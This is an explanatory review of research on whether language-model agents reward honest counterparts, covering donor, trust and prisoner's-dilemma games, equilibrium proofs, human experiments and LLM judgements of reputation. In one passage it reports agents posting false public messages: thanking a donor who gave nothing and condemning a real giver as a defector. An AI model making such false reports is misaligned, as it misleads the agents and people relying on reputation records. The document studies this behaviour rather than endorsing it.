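# Do language-model agents reward honest counterparts? The evidence on reputation

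## What it means for an agent to reward honesty, and how it is tested

A language-model agent is a large language model prompted to choose actions, such as placing an order or making a move in a game with payoffs. When two agents deal with each other, each may see some record of the other's past behavior, which can be a history of moves, a score or reports from other agents. Researchers studying reputation test whether agents treat a counterpart better for having a good record and worse for having a bad one.

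Suppose a buying agent needs a component and finds two selling agents that offer it. One has delivered good parts to every earlier buyer. The other's earlier buyers complain that it charged full price for cheap parts. The buying agent has to pick a seller and settle the terms. It can place an expensive customised order, which pays off only if the part is good, or a cheap standard order, which limits the damage if the part is bad.

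*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets payoffs for a market of this kind. A seller that ships a good part earns 2 on a customised order and nothing on a standard one. A seller that ships a bad part saves the production cost, so it earns 3 on a customised order and 1 on a standard one. Cheating therefore earns 1 more on either type of order, and if buyers ignore records, the cheat keeps that advantage on every sale. If buyers instead give customised orders to sellers with clean records and standard orders to the rest, an honest seller earns 2 a sale and a known cheat earns 1, so the cheat loses on its second sale what it gained on its first. When the buyers are language models, whether honesty is profitable therefore depends on how those models use sellers' records.

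### Three games

Most experiments strip the market down to a small game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation among language models, use these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
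| **Player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whether the other player cooperates (3 rather than 2) or defects (1 rather than 0). But if both defect, they earn 1 each, less than the 2 each they would have earned if both had cooperated.

Only one player decides anything in the donor game, or donation game. The donor may pay a cost *c* to give the recipient a larger benefit *b*, and partners change from round to round, so the recipient cannot repay the donor directly. Zhu and colleagues set *c* at 1 and *b* at 5:

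| Donor's choice | Donor | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 | +5 |
| **Defect** | 0 | 0 |

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) instead let the donor choose how much of its holdings to give up, and the recipient gets twice that amount, so cooperation can vary in degree. If two players decide whether to donate to each other at the same time, they are playing a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs above, each gets 4 if both give and 0 if neither does, while a lone giver loses 1 and its partner gains 5.

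The trust game adds reliance. An investor risks money on a trustee, who can share the gains or keep them. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, the investor has already handed over $1 and decides whether to add another $4. The trustee's business turns every dollar into four, and the trustee decides, without seeing the investor's choice, whether to split the proceeds equally. The investor's payoff comes first:

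| | Trustee shares | Trustee keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor adds $4** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Investor holds back** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Zhu and colleagues use a sequential form of the trust game. The investor sends any part of its holdings, the amount triples, and the trustee sees what it has received before choosing how much to return.

A counterpart's record has different uses in these games. In the trust game, it helps the investor predict whether the trustee will share, even if the two will never meet again and nobody is watching. If the trustee shares, the investor gets 10 by investing and 6 by holding back. If the trustee keeps the money, the investor gets 0 by investing and 4 by holding back. An investor out for its own gain should therefore invest when it thinks the chance of sharing is above one half. Such a prediction doesn't help a donor, because the recipient makes no move and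 giving lowers the donor's payoff by 1 whoever receives the gift. Nor does it help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns one point more whatever a player expects of its partner.

So a donor that gives more to generous recipients must have some other reason. It may be protecting its own record, following a social norm (a rule about which actions toward whom earn a good name), or repeating a pattern from its training data. A buying agent that prefers reliable sellers may only be forecasting how they will behave, so its preference is weaker evidence of reciprocity than the donor's, though that preference may be enough for an honest seller.

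### How a language model plays

The model plays the game through text. A program writes a prompt that sets out the rules and payoffs, the objective and whatever the experimenters want the model to know about its partner. The program then reads an action from the model's reply, works out the payoffs and writes the next prompt.

One of Vallinder and Hughes's sample prompts, set in round 4, pairs a donor holding 74 units with a recipient holding 56. It repeats the strategy the donor wrote for itself before play began, then lists earlier donations. In round 3, the recipient gave 60% of its resources to a second agent. That agent had given 50% to a third agent in round 2, and the third agent had given 50% in round 1. The donor must then think briefly about how its strategy applies and name a number of units to give.

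Experiments differ in how much they tell the model about the game. Tewolde and colleagues leave the game's name out of the prompt and label the actions A0 and A1, so that a model cannot simply repeat what textbooks recommend for the prisoner's dilemma. Their models give a percentage for each action, and a program draws the move from those percentages, because language models are poor at randomising on their own. Zhu and colleagues name the game and ask for a single action with a short justification. Choices in that set-up may depend more on what the model recalls from the literature on the prisoner's dilemma.

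The agent's objective also matters. All three groups instruct the agent to maximise its own total, and Zhu and colleagues add that it is "self-interested, far-sighted, rational". Cooperation under such a prompt shows what a model does when told to look after itself, not how kind it is. A company's purchasing agent would work under different instructions and could behave differently for that reason alone. Smaller differences in wording may matter too. In their prisoner's dilemma prompt, Zhu and colleagues tell the agent to judge whether its opponent is trustworthy "to avoid being exploited", which directs the model toward bad records and gives it no particular reason to favour good ones.

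### Direct and indirect reciprocity

An agent practises direct reciprocity when it treats a partner according to how that partner treated it, as when a buying agent returns to a seller after a good delivery. Under indirect reciprocity, the agent responds to how the partner treated others, for example by placing a first order with a seller because of other buyers' reviews.

Experimenters separate direct responses from responses to reputation by controlling who plays whom. If the same two agents play repeatedly and see only each other's moves, any response to past conduct is direct. Vallinder and Hughes, like Zhu and colleagues in their donor game, arrange the rounds so that no pair meets twice, so a donor can respond only to how the recipient treated others. Tewolde and colleagues run the same games with a fixed partner and with partners that change at random every round.

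Indirect reciprocity requires more than direct reciprocity. Someone has to observe the conduct and report it, and a stranger who had no part in the deal has to believe the report and give something up to act on it. Large markets mostly have to rely on indirect reciprocity, because a buyer often has no past dealings with a seller to go by.

Vallinder and Hughes distinguish downstream reciprocity, which is based on reputation, from upstream reciprocity, in which an agent that has received help goes on to help someone else, whatever that recipient's record. Either kind can produce a high overall rate of giving, so testing for reputation means measuring whether giving varies with the recipient's record.

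### Reward, penalty and gradient

That variation has two parts. The reward for a good record is an agent's rate of cooperation with good-record partners minus its rate with partners who have no record. The penalty for a bad record is its rate with no-record partners minus its rate with bad-record partners. The no-record rate cancels when the two are added, so their sum, the reputation gradient, is the rate with good-record partners minus the rate with bad-record partners.

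Take an agent that cooperates with 70% of partners whose record is good, 60% of partners with no record and 10% of partners whose record is bad. Its gradient is 60 points, and only 10 of them are reward. A second invented agent has the same gradient and none of the same habits:

| | Good record | No record | Bad record | Reward | Penalty | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 70% | 60% | 10% | 10 | 50 | 60 |
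| **Agent B** | 70% | 10% | 10% | 60 | 0 | 60 |

"Agents respond to reputation" describes both A and B, and an experiment that compares only good records with bad ones cannot tell them apart. The difference matters a great deal to a seller. Among buyers like A, a cheat that can return under a new name goes from 10% to 60%, and years of honest dealing add only 10 points more, so the penalty for cheating works only if identities are hard to change. Among buyers like B, a new name doesn't help a cheat and a good record helps a seller a great deal, but an honest newcomer gets almost no business with which to build one. Neither population is obviously the better one to sell to.

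The split between reward and penalty also appears in practice. Tewolde and colleagues report models that penalized defectors heavily by defecting against them, but cooperated *less* with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, which makes the reward negative.

The split is harder to measure than to define. Many designs have no proper no-record condition. In a game of many rounds, partners usually lack a history only in round one, before anyone has gained or lost anything, so a comparison with later rounds mixes the effect of the record with the effect of the stage of play. A partner can also count as having a "good record" after cooperating only in the latest round, even if it defected just before. The rate of cooperation with strangers also limits how large a reward or penalty can appear. An agent that cooperates with 95% of strangers can raise that rate by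 at most 5 percentage points for partners with a good record, however strongly the record influences it, and an agent that refuses nearly all strangers can hardly show a penalty for a bad record.

### Cooperation is not the same as honesty

These games mostly record cooperation rather than truthfulness. A donor that keeps its money has not lied or broken a promise, and neither has a player who defects in the prisoner's dilemma when neither side has said anything beforehand. The donor was ungenerous, but many people would call the refusal fair if the recipient had a bad reputation. A record of such moves shows how an agent has treated others' interests, but not whether it tells the truth or keeps its promises.

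The trust game comes closer to testing honesty. An investor gives money to a trustee and expects a share in return, so a trustee that keeps everything lets down someone who relied on it. If both sides understand the transfer this way, sharing keeps an implied promise, and a record of sharing can stand in for a record of honesty. A seller that charges for a good part and ships a bad one is like a trustee that keeps everything.

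An experiment may not establish that understanding. Tewolde and colleagues' trust game prompt lists only the points attached to A0 and A1, without mentioning investments or returns, so a model that picks the selfish action breaks no stated promise. Zhu and colleagues call the game a trust game in their prompt and show the trustee how much the investor has just put in. This comes closer to testing good faith, though there is still no explicit promise.

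Once agents can make statements, measuring their cooperation is not enough to measure their honesty. In one version of Zhu and colleagues' donor game, the recipient posts a public message about the donor. One agent thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had given nothing. Another, running on a different model, received a gift and condemned the giver as a defector. Neither falsehood lowers the sender's cooperation rate, because recipients have no donation to make. In a further test, Zhu and colleagues let donors report on their own conduct and considered honesty alongside cooperation. Without a separate measure of honesty, evidence that agents favour partners with good records bears on honesty only to the extent that cooperating in that game meant honouring a commitment to someone.

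### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have tested this in six main ways. Single-prompt tests give a model a ready-made record and ask for a judgement or a move. They isolate the record's effect best, because the experimenter can change it and hold everything else fixed, but the model never faces the consequences of its choice. Repeated games with the same partner show whether agents return good treatment over time, but not how they respond to a reputation earned with others. Testing that requires groups with changing partners and public records, which are messier because they come from the agents' own play. Donor games over generations pass the most successful agents' strategies on to new agents, and can show whether a habit of favouring good conduct survives competition. In groups that rely on gossip, agents learn about conduct only from one another's reports, which tests whether reputation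 still works when some reports are false. Market experiments, with prices, product quality and reviews, most closely resemble the case of the buying agent and its two sellers, but so much happens at once that it is hard to say how much of a seller's success is due to its record.

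## When rewarding good conduct is rational

In the donor game, a donor gives up *c* immediately and can gain from the gift only through what other agents do later. Game theorists study this problem with the repeated donation game. Zhu and colleagues prove four results about this game for agents that care only about their own payoffs.

In their version, agents meet in random pairs each round, one as donor and one as recipient. They switch roles every round, and no pair meets twice. So an agent that decides whether to give in one round is the recipient in the next, paired with a donor that may know what it did. Agents discount later payoffs by a factor of δ per round, so a payoff two rounds ahead counts δ² times as much as the same payoff now. The arithmetic is the same if δ is instead the chance that another round follows.

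All four results concern equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, this holds from every point the game could reach, including points it would never reach if everyone followed their strategies. This rules out empty threats, because a threat to punish counts only if the punisher would still want to carry it out when the time came.

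### Four results about the donation game

If everyone knows which round is the last, everyone defects in every round. In a ten-round game with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, a donor in round ten gets −1 by giving and 0 by refusing. It refuses, because there is no later round in which a good record could help it. A donor in round nine knows that it will be a recipient in round ten and that its partner will refuse whatever it does now, so it refuses too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. This argument, called backward induction, holds even if every agent sees every move. Zhu and colleagues criticise Vallinder and Hughes's donor games on these grounds, because the games have a fixed length and cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium. Giving in such a game can still benefit the donor if the other agents favour generous partners anyway, but that depends on those agents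 not reasoning backward.

Everyone also defects in an endless game if only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did. The recipient never meets the donor again and nobody else knows, so refusing has no consequences for the donor. The proof depends on the donor having no later contact with the recipient, even through other agents. In a small group, a recipient that got nothing might refuse its next partner, and the refusals could spread back to the original donor. An endless game in which no two agents meet twice also needs an endless supply of agents, so this result fits a large anonymous market better than a simulation with a dozen agents.

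Once everyone can see every move, cooperation can be an equilibrium, provided δ is at least *c*/*b*. The proof uses a strategy called grim trigger: give as long as nobody has ever refused, and after the first refusal never give again. An agent that gives now pays *c*, receives *b* in the next round, pays *c* in the round after that, and so on. Its discounted total is

−*c* + δ*b* − δ²*c* + δ³*b* − … = (δ*b* − *c*) / (1 − δ²)

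If the agent refuses, all giving stops and it gets 0 from then on, so giving is at least as good as refusing when δ*b* ≥ *c*. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, δ must be at least 0.2 for this to hold. At δ = 0.8, giving is worth (4 − 1)/(1 − 0.64), or about 8.3. At δ = 0.1, it is worth about −0.5, so the agent does better by refusing.

The same threshold applies if agents can't see one another's moves but each recipient publishes a report on its donor. Recipients in this equilibrium report truthfully, even though they gain nothing from either honesty or lying. Others treat a recipient according to what it did as a donor, not what it reported. Any small advantage from a false report, such as damage to a competitor, would therefore give it a reason to lie.

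Zhu and colleagues also point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium in the endless game with public reports. If all agents ignore the records, a gift lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and brings nothing in return, so no agent has a reason to give first, even when δ is high. Reputation can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether a group of language models will cooperate or defect.

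### What a record has to show

Tewolde and colleagues prove a more general theorem for any game with a Nash equilibrium that leaves every player worse off than some other combination of moves would. In their prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point, while mutual cooperation gives each 2. They show that self-interested players can reach the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium of repeated play if the continuation probability is high enough. This holds with one fixed partner or with changing partners who have sufficiently detailed records. As in the donation game, universal defection is also an equilibrium.

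With a fixed partner, the strategy is again grim trigger. A player that defects gets 3 instead of 2 once, then 1 instead of 2 in every later round. At δ = 0.8, the later losses add up to 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4, against a gain of 1. The losses equal the gain at δ = 0.5.

When partners change, players label one another good or bad. Everyone starts out good, and a player who defects against a good partner becomes bad permanently. Defecting against a bad partner doesn't change a player's label. Players cooperate when both are good and defect otherwise. To apply this rule, an agent that sees a defection in its partner's history has to know whether the victim was good or bad at the time. That depends on what the victim had done earlier, and to whom, and so on back to the first round. The proof therefore requires an unlimited history and higher-order information. First-order information covers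 what the partner did, and second-order information adds the labels of the players it did it to.

With first-order records alone, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium. Their proof uses a strategy of cooperating if everyone cooperated in every interaction on record, and defecting otherwise. The threat of punishment deters defection, so nobody ever has to carry it out, and a Nash equilibrium doesn't require that anyone would want to. The strategy also punishes victims, because a player that cooperated with a defector has that defection on its record too. The proof leaves open whether another strategy could make the threat credible with first-order records.

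The weaker guarantee also covers histories cut off after *k* rounds, including the three-round histories in Tewolde and colleagues' main experiments. A defector then faces at least *k* rounds of punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.8, it gains 1 point by defecting and loses 0.8 points if punished for one round, 1.44 for two and 1.95 for three. A three-round history is therefore long enough to make defection unprofitable.

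### When only some agents discriminate

These proofs assume that every agent always uses the full record. Real agents may do so only some of the time. Neither paper works out how much discrimination is enough, but we can calculate it from the payoffs of the donation game with simple arithmetic.

Suppose that only an agent's last action as a donor is visible, and that each turn as a donor is followed by a turn as a recipient. Giving costs *c* now. In the next round it raises the agent's chance of receiving *b* by the reputation gradient, *g*, where a good record simply means having given last time. The agent's next action as a donor then replaces the old one on its record. So giving pays when

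δ × *b* × *g* > *c*, or *g* > *c* / (δ*b*)

If every agent discriminates fully, *g* is 1 and the condition is Zhu and colleagues' threshold again. With weaker discrimination, the result depends heavily on how much good a gift does:

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Gradient needed at δ = 0.8 | Gradient needed with no discounting |
|---|---|---|
| ***b*/*c* = 5** | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| ***b*/*c* = 2** | 0.625 | 0.50 |

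The ratio is 5 in Zhu and colleagues' donor game and 2 in Vallinder and Hughes's. It is also 2 in Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. If some agents give only to those that gave last time and the rest ignore records, the gradient *g* is the share of the population that gives selectively. Giving becomes worthwhile when that share reaches a little over a quarter at a ratio of 5, or nearly two-thirds at a ratio of 2.

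A gradient of 60 points, like that of the invented agents A and B, exceeds the threshold at a ratio of 5 and falls just short of it at a ratio of 2. An established donor always has a last action on record, so it makes no difference to that donor whether the 60 points are reward or penalty. If agents can change their names after a refusal, the reward alone has to exceed *c*/(δ*b*). At a ratio of 5 and δ = 0.8, the reward has to exceed 25 points. Agent B's reward of 60 points is well above that, but agent A's reward of 10 points is too small.

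A longer record lowers the gradient needed to deter a single lapse. If an agent's last three actions as a donor are visible and one refusal among them makes the record bad, a lapse hurts the agent in its next three turns as a recipient, one, three and five rounds later. At δ = 0.8, these turns have weights of 0.8, 0.51 and 0.33, about 1.64 in total, so the gradient needed falls to 0.12 at a ratio of 5 and to 0.30 at a ratio of 2. This applies only to an agent that plans to resume giving. An agent that refuses at every turn saves *c* and forgoes δ*b**g* each time, regardless of the record's length, so deterring it still requires the gradient in the table.

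### Refusing a defector can look like defecting

This condition does not depend on who receives the gift. When others look only at whether an agent gave, a donor has the same reason to give to a known cheat as to an honest agent. With *b* = 5, *c* = 1, δ = 0.8 and full discrimination, a donor that refuses the cheat saves 1 now but loses 4 in the next round, so a self-interested donor should help the cheat. But if every donor does that, cheats receive as much as anyone else, and donors no longer have a reason to give to anybody.

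Zhu and colleagues' proof for public reports doesn't cover the case where a donor with a clean record meets a reported defector. In their strategy, donors refuse anyone whom a recipient has ever reported as a defector, and recipients report every refusal as a defection. The donor is therefore supposed to refuse, but loses its clean record by doing so. With the numbers above, following the strategy is worth 0 to the donor from then on, while helping the defector is worth about 8.3. The result can be repaired if the audience excuses refusals to help reported defectors, which is how Tewolde and colleagues' good and bad labels work.

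Biologists met the same difficulty in the 1990s. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, showed that natural selection can favour individuals that help those who have helped others, even if the same two never meet again. In their model, as Milinski (2016) describes it in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, everyone has an image score that rises by one point with each act of help and falls by one with each refusal, and individuals help those with positive scores. An individual that rightly refuses a low scorer therefore lowers its own score and may go without help. *A tale of two defectors* concluded that image scoring can't support indirect reciprocity once individuals make errors. Errors matter because in a population where everyone always helps, nobody has a bad score until someone fails to help by mistake.

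The same paper favours an alternative called standing, an idea Milinski traces to the economist Robert Sugden. Everyone begins in good standing and loses it by failing to help someone in good standing. Failing to help someone in bad standing does not affect one's own standing.

Image scoring and standing are both social norms. If reputations are only good or bad, a norm based on both the donor's action and the recipient's reputation must cover four cases. The four most common norms are the same for good recipients but differ for bad ones. The last column of the table gives the level of cooperation, from 0 to 1, that each norm, or one close to it, produced in a simulation in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025).

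| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| **Simple standing** | Good | Bad | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| **Shunning** | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |
| **Stern judging** | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | 0.96 |

How a donor that wants to keep a good name would treat a cheat depends on the norm. Under image scoring it has to help. Under simple standing it keeps its good name either way, so it refuses and keeps what it would have given. Under stern judging it also keeps what it would have given by refusing, and refusing is the only way to stay good. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) proposed this as a simple norm that natural selection would favour. Under shunning the donor comes out bad whatever it does, so bad reputations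 spread from one partner to the next. Simple standing is a little more lenient than Sugden's version, because a cheat can regain a good name by refusing another cheat.

In Pires and colleagues' simulation, 100 individuals play donation games at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5. Each always helps, always refuses, or helps only those with a good reputation, and individuals tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. The simulation was designed to test norms drawn from language models, most of which judge by a norm between image scoring and simple standing. The ranking in the table holds when everyone shares one opinion of each individual. When individuals form their own opinions and may disagree, a norm close to stern judging produces almost no cooperation, while one close to image scoring still produces a moderate amount. This is probably because a refusal that looks justified to the donor looks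 like cheating to an observer with a better opinion of the recipient. Image scoring avoids that problem because it ignores the recipient's reputation.

The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa carried out the most thorough search for workable norms. They also considered third-order norms, which take account of the donor's own reputation, and found eight norms that sustain cooperation robustly. These are now known as the leading eight, and they do not include image scoring. According to *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), all eight require donors to help a good recipient and expect a good donor to refuse to help a bad one.

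Wei and colleagues extended the analysis to groups that pay into a common pot. Under the norms that held up best, good players withheld their contribution when just one of their partners had a bad reputation. But always defecting was evolutionarily stable under every norm, because a few newcomers with another strategy would earn less than the defectors around them and die out. With 12 of the 128 best combinations of norm and strategy, a population that started with too few good reputations ended up in near-universal defection.

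### What people do

Human experiments give a benchmark for judging language models. Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, had Swiss students play a donor game in eight groups of ten. The students used pseudonyms and knew the people they helped could not repay them. Each student played both donor and recipient in each of six rounds. Donors saw every choice the recipient had made as a donor, then decided whether to pay 2 francs to give the recipient 4. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had a higher average image score than those who got nothing. Students who seldom gave money gave it only to recipients with very high scores.

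So people discriminate by record. But the comparison doesn't separate reward from penalty, and average scores don't show how large the gradient was. At a ratio of 2, the gradient would have to exceed 0.5 for generosity to bring a net gain, even without discounting.

People also give more when their reputation will matter later. Milinski describes an experiment in which groups of six contributed to a common pot under two pseudonyms, only one of which carried over to a game where a good reputation could earn them money. They contributed much more under that name. In a related experiment, players learned after round 16 that no more rounds of the reputation game would follow, and contributions to the pot collapsed. This is roughly consistent with backward induction, except that the players kept contributing until the announcement.

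Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) tested whether people follow image scoring or standing in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*. Each group had six ordinary players and a seventh whom the experimenters had secretly told never to give. Under both norms, donors should refuse to give to this player. Other players should then hold that refusal against the donor under image scoring, but excuse it under standing.

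When donors refused the seventh player, other players held it against them almost as often as image scoring predicted and much more often than standing predicted. The donors seem to have expected this, because they made up for the refusals by giving more often to everyone else. The experimenters displayed second-order information in 12 groups but not in the other 11, with no obvious effect on the result. Milinski's explanation is that all the players had watched every move anyway.

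Milinski also suggests why people would use image scoring even though it does worse in theory than standing. To apply standing, a player has to trace each refusal back to see whether it was justified, which is impossible if one interaction in the chain is missing. Image scoring needs less complete records, since someone with a score of +15 is still clearly generous if a few interactions have gone unrecorded. A language-model agent that marks down a partner for refusing to help a cheat therefore departs from the norms that do best in theory, but it judges much as these players did.

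## Single-prompt tests of judging and acting on a record

Single-prompt tests vary the record and hold the rest of the prompt fixed. Pires and colleagues used this method to study how models judge someone's conduct. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of social behaviour in language models, used it to test whether models cooperate more with a stranger whose record is good.

### Judging a donor

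The norms in Pires and colleagues' simulation came from 21 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and several small open models. Each model was given 43,200 short stories. In one, the model is told that it knows Wei and Mei, and that it thought well of Mei when it last saw her deal with someone. Mei now needs money to eat and asks Wei for help, which would cost him less than it would benefit her. Wei decides not to help. The model must then give its opinion of Wei as either "good" or "bad".

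The stories cover every combination of five phrasings, 240 ordered pairs of names, nine contexts, two reputations for the recipient and two actions by the donor. Each of the four pairings of action and reputation therefore has 10,800 stories. The model's norm consists of the share of "good" answers for each pairing.

When the recipient was good, nearly all the models agreed. Nineteen approved of every donor who helped, and 20 approved of at most a quarter of those who refused. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which approved of 85% of refusals and so barely distinguished helping from refusing.

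The models disagreed about bad recipients. The table groups them by the norm they come closest to and gives the share of donors they judged good.

| Closest norm | Models | Helped a bad recipient | Refused a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, Mistral Small and Large, Phi-3.5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3 | 96–100% | 3–36% |
| **Halfway from image scoring to simple standing** | Gemma 2 9B, Phi-4, Llama 2 13B | 99–100% | 50–53% |
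| **Simple standing** | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 | 84–100% | 62–73% |
| **Between image scoring and shunning** | Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 8B | 46–61% | 1% |
| **Stern judging** | Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 83% |
| **No clear norm** | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2 | 62–72% | 51–70% |
| **Nearly everyone is good** | Llama 2 7B | 100% | 84% |

Fifteen of the 21 models approved of helping a bad recipient at least 95% of the time. They differ mainly in how often they excuse a donor who refuses to help one. The people in Milinski and colleagues' experiment mostly did not excuse such refusals, and the older and smaller models tend to judge the same way. Later or larger models in the same family are usually more forgiving. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved of 31% of these refusals and GPT-4o of 69%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku approved of 14% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 62%. The Gemma and Llama families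 don't fit this pattern. The newest model in the set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from February 2025, so it's unclear whether the trend has continued.

The percentages for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 cover only the stories they agreed to judge, because Pires and colleagues dropped the answers in which they declined to give a verdict. Both models declined often, mostly when the donor had refused to help or the story left out the costs and benefits. Every recipient is also either good or bad. Without a recipient of unknown reputation, nobody can tell whether a model is being lenient with donors who refuse bad people or strict with donors who refuse good ones.

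### How far the wording shifts the verdict

The context of the story affects the verdicts more than the names do. Some stories mention only a request for help, while others specify money or food and state what the donor would lose and the recipient would gain. On average across the models, the probability of approving a refusal toward a bad recipient was almost 40% lower in the specific stories. Changing the gender or apparent region of the names shifted the average verdict by up to about 10%. For example, a woman who refused a man was judged good more often than a man who refused a woman. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave much the same verdicts throughout, while Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B were sensitive to these details.

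So the same refusal can damage a donor's reputation or leave it intact, depending on how someone describes it. This is a practical problem for any reputation system in which a model reads free-text complaints, since a complainant who lists exactly what they lost because of the refusal will tend to get a harsher verdict on the donor than one who doesn't.

Pires and colleagues also reran four of the models, adding one of four instructions to the prompts each time. The table shows how often each model approved of refusing a bad recipient.

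| Added instruction | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Phi-4 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 69.9% | 52.9% | 20.6% | 1.3% |
| **The goal is to maximise cooperation** | 44.3% | 48.2% | 14.5% | 0.1% |
| **Consider whether the verdict rewards cooperation** | 29.7% | 36.7% | 15.3% | 0.0% |
| **Consider what would happen if everyone judged this way** | 43.2% | 47.0% | 15.1% | 0.0% |
| **Consider what you would have done as the donor** | 67.7% | 84.4% | 13.6% | 0.2% |

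When given the goal of maximising cooperation, all four models became less tolerant of refusals. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B also approved more often of donors who helped bad recipients (up from 62% to 87% and from 61% to 83%, respectively). Both changes bring a model closer to image scoring, which produces less cooperation than simple standing or stern judging when everyone shares one opinion of each person. An operator who asks a model to promote cooperation may therefore get a norm that produces less of it.

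Instructions can also break a model's norm altogether. When Llama 3.1 8B was told to consider what would happen if everyone judged as it did, its approval of donors who helped a *good* recipient fell from 85% to 2%.

### What the verdicts would do to cooperation

Pires and colleagues' simulation assumes that everyone adopts the verdicts of a single model. When people share their opinions, most models produce a cooperation level between 0.5 and 0.75. Llama 3.3 70B produces the most cooperation because its norm is the only one close to stern judging.

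Small differences in how a model treats good recipients greatly affect cooperation. GPT-4o treats bad recipients much as simple standing does, but its norm leads to little cooperation. Pires and colleagues attribute this to its approving of 20% of refusals to help good recipients. Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash treat bad recipients fairly similarly, but Phi-4 approves of 3% of refusals to help good recipients and Gemini approves of 25%, and their levels of cooperation in the simulation are very different. Under Llama 2 7B's norm, nobody has a reason to help, and cooperation disappears.

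When people form separate opinions, cooperation drops to almost zero with Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro but stays moderate with Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose norm is close to image scoring. A market whose agents run on different models and keep their own records would be closer to this case than to one where opinions are shared.

The simulation is about people who copy a model's opinions, though, so it doesn't show how the models themselves would act on a bad opinion of someone. A model gives up nothing by calling a donor good, and it might still decline to cooperate with that donor when cooperating means it would lose points.

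### Acting on a public score

In Jung and colleagues' test, a model plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The model therefore earns less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the stranger does. The prompt gives the stranger's public score, from −5 to +5, and the moves behind it. Each cooperation counts +1 and each defection −1, so a stranger with a score of +3 might have cooperated four times and defected once.

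The prompt states in half of the trials that the model's own move will go on a public record that future opponents will see, and in the other half that the move is anonymous. Jung and colleagues ran 1,000 of these trials, spread about evenly over the 11 scores, plus ten control trials with no score or history.

The tests covered five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B are instruction-tuned chat models, which answer more directly. The gradient in the table is the rate of cooperation with strangers who scored +3 or more minus the rate with strangers who scored −3 or less.

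| | Reputation gradient | Effect of being observed | Cooperation with no record shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models** | 0.532 | 0.116 | 0.600 |
| **Chat models** | 0.372 | 0.039 | 0.200 |

Both groups of models cooperated much more with high scorers than with low scorers, which is indirect reciprocity. The effect is large for a cue that takes up two lines of a prompt. The gap was wider for the reasoning models, though these averages may hide big differences between models. In the same researchers' repeated games, Qwen3-8B distinguished clearly between generous and exploitative partners, while Olmo hardly did.

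### How much is reward and how much is penalty

The score-by-score figure in *SODE* shows that cooperation rises with the stranger's score, most steeply for the reasoning models as scores go from negative to positive. The figure can't show how much of this rise is reward for a good record and how much is penalty for a bad one, because a stranger with no record has no score to compare against. A score of 0 can't serve as that baseline, because it means the stranger has defected as often as they have cooperated.

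The control trials do provide a no-record rate, and this puts some limits on the split. The reasoning models cooperated in 60% of these trials. A good record can't raise that rate above 100%, so the reward is at most 40 points, and at least 13 of the 53 points must be penalty. The chat models cooperated in only 20%, so their penalty is at most 20 points, and at least 17 of their 37 points must be reward. The full ranges are wide:

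| | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models** | −0.07 to 0.40 | 0.13 to 0.60 |
| **Chat models** | 0.17 to 0.80 | −0.43 to 0.20 |

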